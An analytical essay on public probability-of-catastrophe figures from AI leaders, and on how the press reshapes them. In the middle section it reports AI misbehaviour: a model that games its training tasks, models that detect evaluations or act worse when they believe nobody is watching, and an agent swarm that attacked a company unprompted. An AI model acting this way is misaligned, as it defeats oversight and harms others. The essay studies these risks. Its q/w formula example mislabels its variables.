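Musk deferred to Hinton in March 2024, but which of Hinton's statements he had in mind is unclear. The earliest firm record of Hinton giving 10 to 20 percent is the METR recording from that June, and press reports from before then credit Hinton with a single figure of 10 percent. Musk may have heard Hinton give the range earlier, or he may have remembered the 10 percent and added the 20 himself.

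Musk had agreed with Hinton, but within weeks the press was reporting the reverse. VCPost's *Elon Musk Claims AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024), summarising a Business Insider report on the summit, said that Hinton "agreed with the billionaire". By June, Hinton had expressed general agreement with Musk about the threat from AI. Benzinga quotes him as telling Bloomberg that Musk had called AI a real threat, and that although he disagreed with much of what Musk said, "that aspect I do agree with". Hinton's agreement did not involve a percentage, and the two men's figures were not linked until his CBS interview the following April.

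Someone who sees both figures in a list may think two experts reached the same answer independently. To illustrate the difference this makes with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19, and treats one well-informed person's worry as enough evidence to triple the odds. After hearing Hinton, the reader is at 3 to 19, about 14 percent. If Musk reached the same view by studying the question himself, his worry would triple the odds again, to 9 to 19, or about 32 percent. If he was only repeating Hinton, he adds no evidence and the reader should stay at 14 percent.

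The truth is probably somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If both people are equally reliable, their average is as good as the average of 2/(1 + ρ) independent estimates. That is two estimates when ρ is 0, but only about 1.1 when ρ is 0.8.

Musk was worried about AI independently of Hinton. He had been talking about its dangers for about a decade, and in 2023, when Hinton was only beginning to speak out, Musk signed an open letter asking developers to slow down. Their agreement is therefore some evidence that people from quite different positions take the danger seriously. But it is hardly any evidence for 10 to 20 percent over, say, 3 or 40 percent, because Musk cited Hinton as his reason for the figure. And if Musk was deferring to Hinton's expertise, he was relying on Hinton's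 public estimate, which Hinton had already adjusted to take account of other people's opinions.

Hinton and Musk may also have meant different events when they agreed. On CBS, Hinton was talking about AI taking control. Musk's remarks to The Economist more than a year later imply that a takeover is likely, so the 10 to 20 percent could only cover a takeover that ends badly. But his views may have shifted in between.

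### Why does he expect it to go well?

Musk has said more about why the outcome should be good than about why the chance of a bad one is 10 or 20 percent. At the Abundance Summit he stressed honesty as the key to safe AI. He explained more fully to The Economist that nobody will control an AI vastly smarter than its makers, so people should try to give it good values, and that the most important thing is for it to be "maximally truth-seeking" and curious. He said an AI like that would "foster humanity". He jokingly credited this idea to his "biological neural net", which is a fair description of an intuition.

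The weak step in Musk's argument is from curiosity to care, because an AI could want to know the truth about people without wanting them to flourish. It could learn a great deal about humanity from experiments that no one would volunteer for. Musk's own comparison to chimpanzees supports this objection. People have studied chimpanzees closely for decades out of curiosity, and have meanwhile cleared much of the forest the animals live in. Musk could reply that people cleared the forest because they compete with chimpanzees for land, and that an AI in an age of abundance would have no such need. That reply works only if there is enough for the AI's purposes as well as ours.

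Even if the argument works, it doesn't produce a number, because Musk hasn't said how likely it is that developers can make an AI truth-seeking, or that a truth-seeking AI would be kind.

### Worth the risk, or impossible to stop?

When Musk first gave his figure, at the Abundance Summit, he said that AI development should continue because the likely benefits outweighed the dangers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, pointed out that seven months later he was raising billions of dollars for his own AI company, xAI.

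"Outweigh" can mean that the good outcome is more likely, which follows directly from 80 to 20. It can also mean that the gamble is worth taking, but that depends on how good and how bad the outcomes would be. Let *G* be how much better abundance would be than the present, and *L* how much worse extinction would be. At a 20 percent risk, building the technology is better than never building it only if 0.8*G* is greater than 0.2*L*, so *G* must be more than a quarter of *L*. At 10 percent, *G* must be more than a ninth of *L*. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations in *L* may think it is far too large for *G* to reach either threshold, while someone who expects the abundance to last for those generations may put *G* just as high.

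In July 2025, at the launch of xAI's model Grok 4, Musk asked whether AI would be bad or good for humanity and predicted that it would most likely be good (Fortune, 2025). He said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility of a bad outcome, because even then "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". This explains how Musk lives with the risk, but it gives no reason to accept it to anyone who would rather not see that outcome.

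By 2026 Musk mainly argued that nobody could stop AI. He told The Economist that he saw no way to halt its momentum, and that even if there were a stop button "we probably shouldn't press it". Minton Beddoes asked if he would board one of his own rockets with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would blow up and kill him. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he replied, changing her question about whether to take a risk into one about a risk he couldn't avoid.

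Musk's account of his own career is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can stop AI, which would make it irrelevant whether the gamble is a good one. He said in the same interview that he had helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic then grew out of OpenAI, and that both had sped up AI without his intending it. If one person's decisions could speed up AI that much, other decisions could presumably slow it down. He also accepted that people can try to "minimize the probability of the bad outcome", and proposed that rival companies test each other's most advanced models for a week or two before release. The proposal only makes sense if the risk depends on what the companies do, and he did not say whether his 10 to 20 percent assumed that they would adopt it.

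## What did Dario Amodei and other company heads mean by their figures?

Dario Amodei has given slightly higher odds than Musk, but by September 2026 he had come to think a single percentage was a poor way to describe a danger that depends so much on what the companies do.

At a Fortune conference in Utah in July 2023, the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei about existential risk. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reports that Amodei sorted the dangers by when they would arrive. He said bias and misinformation were already here, and that in a couple of years people would be able to do "very bad things" with models that were good at science and biology. Later still, he said, models that act on their own might become hard to stop, and existential risk was "the extreme end" of that worry. Kahn then asked if he was an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei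 guessed that things would go really well, but put the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%".

Kahn's second question was about Amodei's general outlook, so the answer probably covers more than the extreme end.

Three months later Amodei gave a wider range on the investor Logan Bartlett's podcast. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All with Daniel H Wilson* quotes him as putting the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" between 10 and 25 percent. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) quotes the same words under a headline about a one-in-four chance of "destroying humans".

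| Date and setting | Answer | Event, in his words |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Fortune conference | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | "This will go wrong" |
| October 2023, Bartlett's podcast | 10 to 25 percent | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" |
| September 2025, Axios summit | 25 percent | Things go "really, really badly" |
| January 2026, essay | "Our odds are good" | People overcome the risks |
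| September 2026, CNN | "Not all that high" | "Things go wrong" |

None of these answers has a deadline. The quoted sentence about catastrophe has no date, though the podcast episode's title, which *EP 82* (Bartlett, 2023) gives as predictions "through 2030", might suggest one.

It isn't clear that Amodei grew more worried between 2023 and 2025. The 25 percent he gave at the summit was the top of the range he had given on the podcast. Axios wrote at the time that he had been on the record with 25 percent before, but left out the lower end of the range. If his view in 2023 was near 10 percent, the odds he gave tripled from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, but if it was near 25 percent, they barely changed.

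The wording doesn't explain the difference between his figures either. "Go wrong" covers more than a civilisation-scale catastrophe, so someone whose views hadn't changed should give it the higher probability, but Amodei gave it the lower one. He may have become more worried in those three months, but more likely he wasn't choosing his words or numbers that carefully.

### How bad is "really, really badly"?

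TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took Amodei's phrase at the September 2025 summit to mean a "society-ending disaster", which is broader than extinction.

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published four months later, is the best guide to what he had in mind. He asks readers to picture a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", 50 million AI minds each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and to consider what a national security adviser would fear from it. The country might turn against people of its own accord. Terrorists might use it to cause destruction, or a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even if it traded peacefully, it might put huge numbers of people out of work or concentrate wealth among very few people. The speed of change might also destabilise the world in ways that are hard to foresee.

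Most of these outcomes, including dictatorship and mass unemployment, would not cause human extinction. Even the terrorist attack that worries Amodei most, one with a biological weapon, would probably fall far short of extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, which summarised the essay, quotes him on casualties "potentially in the millions or more". An attack that killed ten million people would be among the worst events in history, but more than 99.8 percent of humanity would survive it.

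Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If that alone counted as things going really, really badly, his figure would have to be well above 25 percent. So any economic disaster included in the 25 percent must be a worse one, perhaps mass unemployment that governments fail to deal with.

Invented numbers show how small the chance of extinction could be. Suppose each of the five dangers has the same probability *p* of ending in disaster, and that they are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

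1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.25

which makes *p* about 5.6 percent. If a third of the disasters in which AI turns against people ended in extinction, and none of the others did, the chance of extinction would be just under 2 percent. A person with those beliefs could truthfully answer 25 percent to a question about things going really badly and 2 percent to a question about everyone dying.

The five dangers aren't independent, because a reckless race between companies would make several of them worse at once. When disasters tend to happen together, each has to be more likely for the total to reach 25 percent. The chance of extinction could then be higher than in the example, though it can't exceed 25 percent. Amodei gave no lower limit at the summit.

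### Why he thinks AI might turn against people

Amodei's essay covers the first danger in much more detail than any of his interviews. He rejects the view that AI can't go rogue because engineers train it to obey. He also rejects the opposite view, that training will inevitably teach AI to seek power, which rests on a version of Hinton's sub-goal argument. Amodei thinks people who make that argument mistake a tidy theory for proof. The argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

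Amodei accepts a weaker claim, that training is closer to growing something than to building it, and that models develop all sorts of odd behaviour, some of which will be persistent and some destructive. For example, a model might conclude that it is playing a video game in which it wins by eliminating the other players. A very capable system with such a fault would be dangerous, and we can see this without predicting the specific fault.

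One of Anthropic's experiments shows how such a fault can arise. Researchers told their model Claude not to cheat on its training tasks, but gave it tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and then behaved destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by instead telling Claude to cheat because this would help them understand the tasks, and Claude continued to see itself as good.

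That repair worked because the researchers had noticed the problem. Amodei worries about problems they miss, and testing before release may not catch them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test. When researchers altered the inner workings of a test model to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

These results are good evidence that the risk isn't zero, and they give some support to his view that disaster is not inevitable, since researchers could fix the fault they found. But they are not enough to calculate 25 percent or any other figure. That would require knowing how many hidden faults remain in future models, how often a fault leads to a serious attack on people, and how often such an attack succeeds. The experiments measure how particular models behave in particular set-ups, not the danger that Amodei calls a "measurable probability".

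### No room for an ordinary future

At the summit Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that the future goes really badly and a 75 percent chance that it goes really well. Seven weeks earlier, in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz, he had discussed a third possibility, that AI progress stalls within two years. He put the chance of that at "20 or 25%," according to Singju Post's transcript.

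A world in which AI stalled would probably be neither wonderful nor catastrophic. People would have useful chatbots and coding tools, without the rapid cures that Amodei hopes for or the machine takeover that he fears. If this outcome has a 20 percent chance, the probabilities of the three outcomes add up to 120 percent.

Amodei's figures can be reconciled in more than one way. He may have meant the 25 and 75 percent to apply only if AI becomes very powerful. Multiplying 25 percent by the 80 percent chance that progress continues then gives an overall risk of 20 percent. Or perhaps 25 percent was the overall risk, and a stall would prevent the disaster. In that case, the risk if progress continues is 0.25/0.8, or about 31 percent, and the chance of a really good future is at most 55 percent rather than 75. He may also have thought of a stall as only a delay, which would need no separate probability.

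"One in four" is a natural way to say that something is unlikely but well worth worrying about, so it would be a mistake to read much into the difference between Amodei's 25 percent and Musk's 20.

### From one number to a fork in the road

Amodei seems to have dropped the figure in 2026. When he weighs the dangers together in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, without giving a number.

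In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) based the case on two recent developments, not on a p(doom). AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This warning is much more specific than any of his percentages because he described an event and gave a time frame, though he attached no probability to it.

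On the day the essay appeared, Anderson Cooper of CNN asked Amodei for the percent chance that AI kills all humans. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that week over this danger. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* reports Amodei's reply that he "used to talk in that way" because it was an easy way to express some chance of things going wrong, "but it's not all that high". NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* punctuates the answer differently, so that "not all that high" reads as his current opinion.

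If The Tribune is right, Amodei was describing what his old figures had meant, and "not all that high" could include a one-in-four chance of disaster. If NDTV is right, he was giving a new estimate without a number, and viewers could not tell whether it was above or below 25 percent. He did not say in either version that the old figure was wrong.

Amodei told Cooper that a phrase like "a 10% chance" sounds like a roll of the dice. He preferred to describe different paths, and said the risk is very low if the industry takes the right ones but could be higher than 10 percent if it takes the wrong ones. He said going too slowly would also be dangerous, because the "wrong people" would end up in charge of the technology. Cooper had asked about the death of all humans, but Amodei's answer again included the wrong government winning the race.

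The split can be written as a sum. Let *q* be the chance that the industry takes a wrong path, *w* the risk of disaster if it does, and *r* the risk if it doesn't:

P(disaster) = *qw* + (1 − *q*)*r*

Suppose the total risk is 25 percent, and the risk if the industry chooses well (*r*) is 2 percent. If the industry has a 50 percent chance of choosing badly (*w*), then a bad choice has about a 48 percent chance of ending in catastrophe (*q*). If *w* is 25 percent, *q* is 94 percent, so the industry will probably choose well, but a bad choice is nearly always disastrous. Someone who hears only "25 percent" can't tell these cases apart, so Amodei is right that the paths are more informative. They also show the value of good choices, since choosing well cuts the risk from 25 percent to 2 in both cases.

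But splitting up the risk doesn't get rid of the total, because anyone with an opinion about how likely the industry is to choose well can use it to calculate the overall risk. Amodei may dislike the result because it treats his own decisions as a matter of chance. As the head of one of the leading companies, he can influence *q*. Most of Cooper's viewers have almost no influence over it, so for them the outcome is rather like a roll of the dice.

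In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled in November that people in his early years in the field had imagined "some fixed, random probability of disaster", and that he had believed this was fundamentally wrong. His 2025 figure doesn't contradict that belief. A doctor can estimate a smoker's chance of lung cancer even though it depends on whether he quits. The estimate would be more useful if the doctor also gave the chance for a patient who quits. Amodei says only that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small".

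The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic published a rating of "low" for the risk of its own models going off the rails, up from "very low". That rating is compatible with a much higher risk from AI as a whole, which also depends on other companies, on models that don't exist yet and on what people do with them.

### Answers without a percentage

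The podcaster Lex Fridman raised p(doom) with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, in 2025. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Pichai said he was optimistic about the doom scenarios, but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He argued that the higher the risk, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10 percent.

Pichai's answer is less contradictory than it sounds, because a leader could call the underlying risk "pretty high" and honestly give a low p(doom). If the underlying risk is 20 percent and people have an even chance of rallying to prevent the disaster, the final risk is 10 percent. If the underlying risk is 60 percent, but this alarms people so much that they have a 90 percent chance of preventing the disaster, the final risk is only 6 percent. These numbers are invented, as Pichai gave none.

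Pichai's argument depends on people seeing the danger in time. They could get little warning if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, as Amodei fears. The events of 2026 give some support to Pichai's argument, because the Hugging Face attack did little lasting damage and Amodei called for a slowdown within two months. They are only a partial test, since calling for a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

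Two other company heads backed Amodei's plan at once. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward" but that the details needed work.

Both men's support for the plan shows that they take the danger seriously enough to accept some delay, at least if their competitors do too. It doesn't show that either shares Amodei's 25 percent estimate. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent could support the same plan, because 1 percent is an enormous risk when billions of lives are at stake. So could someone who mainly fears cyberattacks and doesn't expect extinction.

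Public statements may also understate what company heads believe. Coxon claimed in his resignation post that many executives choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. He named nobody in that passage, so readers can't check the claim against any particular leader. Hinton's remark at METR is a documented case of a speaker giving the public a lower figure than his own, but he was deferring to colleagues, while Coxon was accusing executives of managing their image.

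## How did interviews and headlines change what was said?

Most people who know one of these percentages read it in a headline or saw it in a short clip, after an interviewer had framed the question and an editor had cut the answer. Two of Hinton's BBC interviews are useful examples because his words are on record and many outlets reported them.

### "Not really" on the Today programme

Sajid Javid, a former chancellor of the exchequer, was a Christmas guest editor of Today, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, in December 2024. His key theme was AI, according to BBC Radio 4's *Bonus: Sir Sajid Javid guest edits Today*. Hinton was asked whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse, so the question already contained a number. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he said. Javid remarked, "You're going up." Hinton replied, "If anything," and began to explain that people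 have never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves.

The Guardian quoted this exchange in its article but wrote in its headline that Hinton had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity. The Irish Examiner used the same wording.

In betting odds, a 10 percent chance is 9 to 1 against and a 20 percent chance is 4 to 1 against. Hinton's range was 10 to 20 percent, so at the lower end his odds had not changed.

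Hinton's estimate was no higher than his last one. Asked whether he had changed his mind, he said "not really" and gave 10 to 20 percent, the same range he had given at METR six months earlier. The headline is still partly defensible, because that range is higher than the one in ten mentioned in the question. Javid took it as a rise, and Hinton's "if anything" leans towards agreeing with him.

Later versions made the rise look more definite. Three days after the broadcast, Macao News' *AI's 'godfather' thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more likely* (2024) reported that Hinton had raised his prediction from 10 percent to "as much as 20 percent". It omitted the lower end of the range, so readers couldn't see that his answer still included 10 percent. The Consumers' Association of Penang's *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations*, a repost of an American news story, kept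 the whole range but reported that Hinton "believes chances are growing". ZME Science left out the comparison with his earlier figure and called "10% to 20%" a "chilling response".

| On air | In print |
|---|---|
| The question is whether he has changed his mind about one in ten | The question is how he assesses "the potential AI apocalypse" (ZME Science) |
| Hinton answers "Not really" | He believes "chances are growing" (Consumers' Association of Penang) |
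| He gives "10% to 20%" | "As much as 20 percent" (Macao News) |
| Javid says "You're going up" | Hinton "shortens odds" (The Guardian) |

Javid was giving his own interpretation, but in the headlines it became something Hinton had done.

Like the Irish Examiner, Macao News and the Penang repost linked the growing danger to Hinton's remark about faster progress. But he did not give faster progress as a reason for changing his number, and his "not really" suggests that he hadn't changed it.

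### One percentage and three researchers

The second case began with three posts on X in September 2026, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes. Jacob Coxon, who was resigning from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no percentage. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years.

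Coxon's deadline was a little over four years away, if the decade ends with 2030, while Hubinger was looking ten years ahead. The difference matters because, at a steady yearly risk, a 10 percent chance over ten years comes to only about 4 percent by the end of 2030.

Axios introduced all three researchers as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which was Coxon's deadline but not Hubinger's. Reporters also sometimes made the warnings weaker than they were. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (Williamson, 2026) gives Coxon a longer deadline in its headline than he gave, although the article quotes him correctly. In another article that day, Axios described the researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity, which is true of Hubinger's figure but would also be true of a one-in-a-billion chance.

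Some outlets also misidentified the source of the number. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former employee, apparently confusing him with Coxon. *"AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), credited Coxon with the estimate of more than 10 percent. Readers might reasonably give the two men's statements different weight, because Coxon had left and was urging others to act, while Hubinger was speaking against his employer's commercial interest while still working there. Some people doubted that Hubinger's post went against that interest. Axios reported that many saw it as either a communications blunder or fear marketing, weeks before an expected stock market listing.

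Hubinger had written "I personally think", but few readers of the headlines would have known. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* attributed the figure to a researcher but made it sound like something he had discovered about AI. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) put its paraphrase in quotation marks, as though they were his own words. Sky News' *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) put only "could kill all humans" in quotation marks.

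The phrase "a 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans" is also odd, because "chance" and "could" both express uncertainty. Read literally, it gives the chance that AI will become able to kill everyone, which must be at least as high as the chance that it will do so. For example, if there is a 40 percent chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, and a 25 percent chance that it then does so, the chance of extinction is 10 percent. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance of extinction, and most readers probably took it that way, but a question about that chance would be clearer with "will" instead of "could".

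Hubinger added that current chatbots pose a low risk of extinction and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports this, but a reader who sees only "AI has over 10% chance" could easily think he meant today's chatbots.

### What Hinton told Newsnight

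The day after the posts, Victoria Derbyshire of BBC Newsnight asked Hinton if he believed there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. NDTV has the fullest account of his answer. He said that the chance was extremely hard to estimate, because people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than they are, and that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said, then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

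Derbyshire pointed out that he had just said 10 percent didn't seem unreasonable. "Yes," Hinton replied. "Wow... oh my God," she said.

The event, the period and the percentage all came from the question. "Not an unreasonable estimate" means only that Hinton wouldn't reject 10 percent. He might have said the same of 20 percent, since his usual range is 10 to 20. His answer also left out Hubinger's "more than" and addressed only 10 percent, although "more than 10 percent" could mean 12 or 60. His "Yes" confirmed only that Derbyshire had quoted him correctly.

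Hinton seems to have said twice that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, once after dismissing 1 percent and once after accepting 10 percent, so the caveat was not an afterthought. NDTV and 凤凰网 both report it in both places.

Hinton's longer answer was missing from the version that spread most easily. The text of Newsnight's post on X, which NDTV Profit embedded in its article, began with Derbyshire repeating his words, followed by his "Yes" and her reaction. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) transcribed the conversation from the same point. One viewer directed others to the 41-second mark for her reaction, so the video probably included the longer answer, but people who only read the post would not have seen it. The next morning, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026)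 quoted the estimate without the caveat or the ten-year timeframe.

| Report | "Nobody knows" | Ten-year period | Who gets credit for "more than 10 percent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV | Kept | Kept | Nobody by name |
| NDTV Profit | Kept | Kept | Nobody by name |
| International Business Times Australia | Kept | Kept | Hubinger |
| 凤凰网 | Kept | Kept | Coxon |
| Semafor | Dropped | Dropped | An Anthropic alignment scientist |
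| The Poke | Dropped | Dropped | An Anthropic researcher |

Articles preserved the caveat better than headlines did. 凤凰网 opened its article with Hinton's view that the probability is hard to estimate, but its headline, in English translation, was that a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity "is not alarmism". The headline also changed his meaning, turning a discussion of whether 10 percent was plausible into a defense of people accused of scaremongering for using the number. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) came closest to preserving the uncertainty in a headline, with the question "Could AI really kill humans within a decade?"

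Readers who see only "10 percent" in a headline can't tell that Hinton would probably have accepted several other numbers too. They may also treat his answer as independent support for Hubinger's estimate, although the question he was answering contained that estimate. Headline writers have little space for a caveat like Hinton's. The caveat doesn't make the danger small, since he used the same uncertainty to argue against 1 percent.

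### Did the estimate go up or down?

Hinton's two figures were attached to different periods, so the lower second figure doesn't necessarily mean he had become slightly less worried. In December 2024 he said 10 to 20 percent, which press reports applied to the next 30 years. In September 2026 he accepted 10 percent when Derbyshire asked about the next ten years.

If the risk is the same every year, 10 to 20 percent over 30 years is about 3.5 to 7 percent over the first ten. On that assumption, 10 percent in ten years is a higher risk than either end of the old range. Over 30 years it would come to

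1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

or about 27 percent. The risk may not be steady, and Hinton may not have thought about the periods at all. He did say on Newsnight that he thought disaster could come sooner. According to 凤凰网, he had once thought in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. That is a clearer sign of growing concern than anything he said on Today, where newspapers reported that his estimate had gone up.

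### How a figure changes on the way to the reader

When an interviewer supplies the figure, the answer mainly shows whether the speaker objects to it. In Geneva, Nicholas Thompson offered Hinton 20 percent, and Hinton replied "more or less, yes". Thompson's number may also have pulled Hinton's answer towards it, an effect called anchoring that Hemming and colleagues try to prevent. An open question avoids this problem but may not produce a usable number, as when Hinton answered 0 to 100 percent on CBS in March 2023.

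That interview also shows how dropping a caveat can change the way a remark sounds. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, a 2023 forum post, responded to news articles that quoted Hinton as saying it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. Its author thought the articles often left out too much context, and posted the rest of the quote, in which Hinton added, "That's all I'll say". In context, the remark was closer to a refusal to estimate than to the considered warning it sounds like on its own. Even a one-sentence summary can keep a caveat, as Digital Watch did when it included "just gut feelings" in its summary of what Hinton said in Geneva.

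Publicity for an interview can leave out the lower end of a range. The blurb for The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), a podcast interview with Hinton, says the interview will explain why there is "a real 20% chance" of human extinction. Two months earlier, on CBS, he had given a range of 10 to 20 percent and called it a wild guess. A reader of the blurb would not know that he also considered 10 percent plausible, and the word "real" makes the number sound like a finding.

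A change in the event being predicted is harder to spot because the percentage stays the same. In the CBS remarks that Nolan quotes, Hinton gave 10 to 20 percent as the chance that AI will "take over", and the CBS News headline, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, describes the same event. Axios later gave 10 to 20 percent as Hinton's estimate for human extinction. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since Axios may have been drawing on reports of the Today interview, which did describe the event as extinction. But Axios readers can't tell which interview the figure came from, or that Hinton had used it for both takeover and extinction.

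Semafor's headline presented Paul Christiano and Hinton as reaffirming a warning of human extinction, but the article quotes Christiano on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in which "most people could die", which falls short of extinction. Cutting a quotation short can also change which outcome it describes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quoted Marks on "human extinction" but left out the parenthesis that followed, which added "similarly bad outcomes".

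Reporters can also make a guess sound like a calculation. Axios wrote that leading AI researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk of human extinction. Yoshua Bengio did name inputs for his figure of 20 percent, including a 50 percent chance that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade. But Hinton, Musk and Amodei gave their figures without showing a calculation. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", a remark that International Business Times Australia includes. The word "calculate" could lead some readers to trust the numbers too much, and others to dismiss the whole concern when they learn that the most famous numbers are guesses.

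The computer scientist Cal Newport went further and treated an estimate as a threat. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he quotes Hubinger's post accurately but accuses the researchers of bragging about a weapon they have no interest in stopping. Hubinger had admitted a danger, writing that Anthropic was trying its best and had no plan yet, but had not declared an intention to hurt anyone. Newport does have a point about responsibility, because people who build AI have some control over what they build, unlike a weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of a storm.

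Newport also argues that Hubinger was talking about language models connected to hacking tools and left running for days without supervision. He thinks companies could give up such systems without losing much. But Hubinger had said that his worry was superintelligence. Newport's doubt that these systems can become superintelligent by themselves is a reason to reject Hubinger's estimate, but the estimate was still about superintelligence.

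These examples show that such changes happen, but not how often. Measuring that would take a content analysis, in which researchers choose a sample of coverage by a fixed rule and two people separately compare each item with the recording. The researchers could then count how many articles kept or dropped a caveat. The 2023 forum post was an informal check of one quotation.

### Lists of p(doom) values

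Once a figure is reduced to a single number, it is easy to list with others. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* places people on a "p(doom) scale", with Yann LeCun at the optimistic end, below 0.01 percent. The article defines doom as AI taking over the planet or doing something to destroy us, so the scale combines the two outcomes.

International Business Times Australia compares figures from Hinton, Hubinger, Amodei and Yudkowsky and calls them "different numbers on the same claim", that AI's default course isn't safe. All four would probably agree with that claim, but their numbers don't measure it. Hinton was responding to a figure for the chance that everyone would die within ten years, and Hubinger gave a minimum probability for the same event. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent was for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, with no stated deadline. Yudkowsky's near-certainty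 assumes that someone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

The best-known list is a table in Wikipedia's article on p(doom). In autumn 2026 it had 39 names, including Nobel laureates, company heads, technology journalists and a live streamer. Each row has a percentage, usually a date, and notes that mostly identify the person. Any explanation of what the percentage refers to is in a footnote.

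Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, is listed at 10 percent and Hubinger at more than 10, but Ord's figure covers the next hundred years and Hubinger's covers the next ten. Similar numbers can therefore reflect very different levels of alarm. A risk of 10 percent per decade would come to about 65 percent over a century. That isn't Hubinger's own estimate, as he might well expect the danger to pass once people have either solved the problem or failed to.

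Christiano's row lists 50 percent. According to a footnote, this was roughly his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave about 20 percent for extinction and about 20 percent for an AI takeover, with some overlap. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) used his figure of 10 to 20 percent for a takeover that leaves many or most people dead. Both figures are his, but a reader who saw them could easily conclude that he had changed his mind or that one source was wrong.

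Even the ranges in the table don't all mean the same thing. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, is listed at 5 to 50 percent because his answer depends on what counts as doom. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10 to 90 percent. He had said he had little sympathy for people who, assuming powerful AI arrives soon, put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90. The table presents this comment on other people's overconfidence as his own estimate.

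Roman Yampolskiy's range of 99.9 to 99.999999 percent combines two separate statements. It looks like the narrowest range in the table, but humanity's chance of survival is one in a thousand at the lower figure and one in a hundred million at the higher, a 100,000-fold difference.

Some of the dates are unreliable too. The entry for Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is dated May 2025 because that is when an editor looked up the page, but its source is an online question-and-answer session from 2011. A reader using the table to see how opinion had changed since GPT-4 would include Legg's answer, which he gave more than a decade before the model existed. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent is dated to the Axios summit, where he gave only the 25 percent figure.

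Editors have handled other entries well, including Hinton's, which gives both his own estimate of more than 50 percent and the lower figure that takes account of other people's views. Most news articles leave out the lower figure. Readers can also find the original statements through the links in the footnotes, as long as people keep the footnotes when they copy the table.

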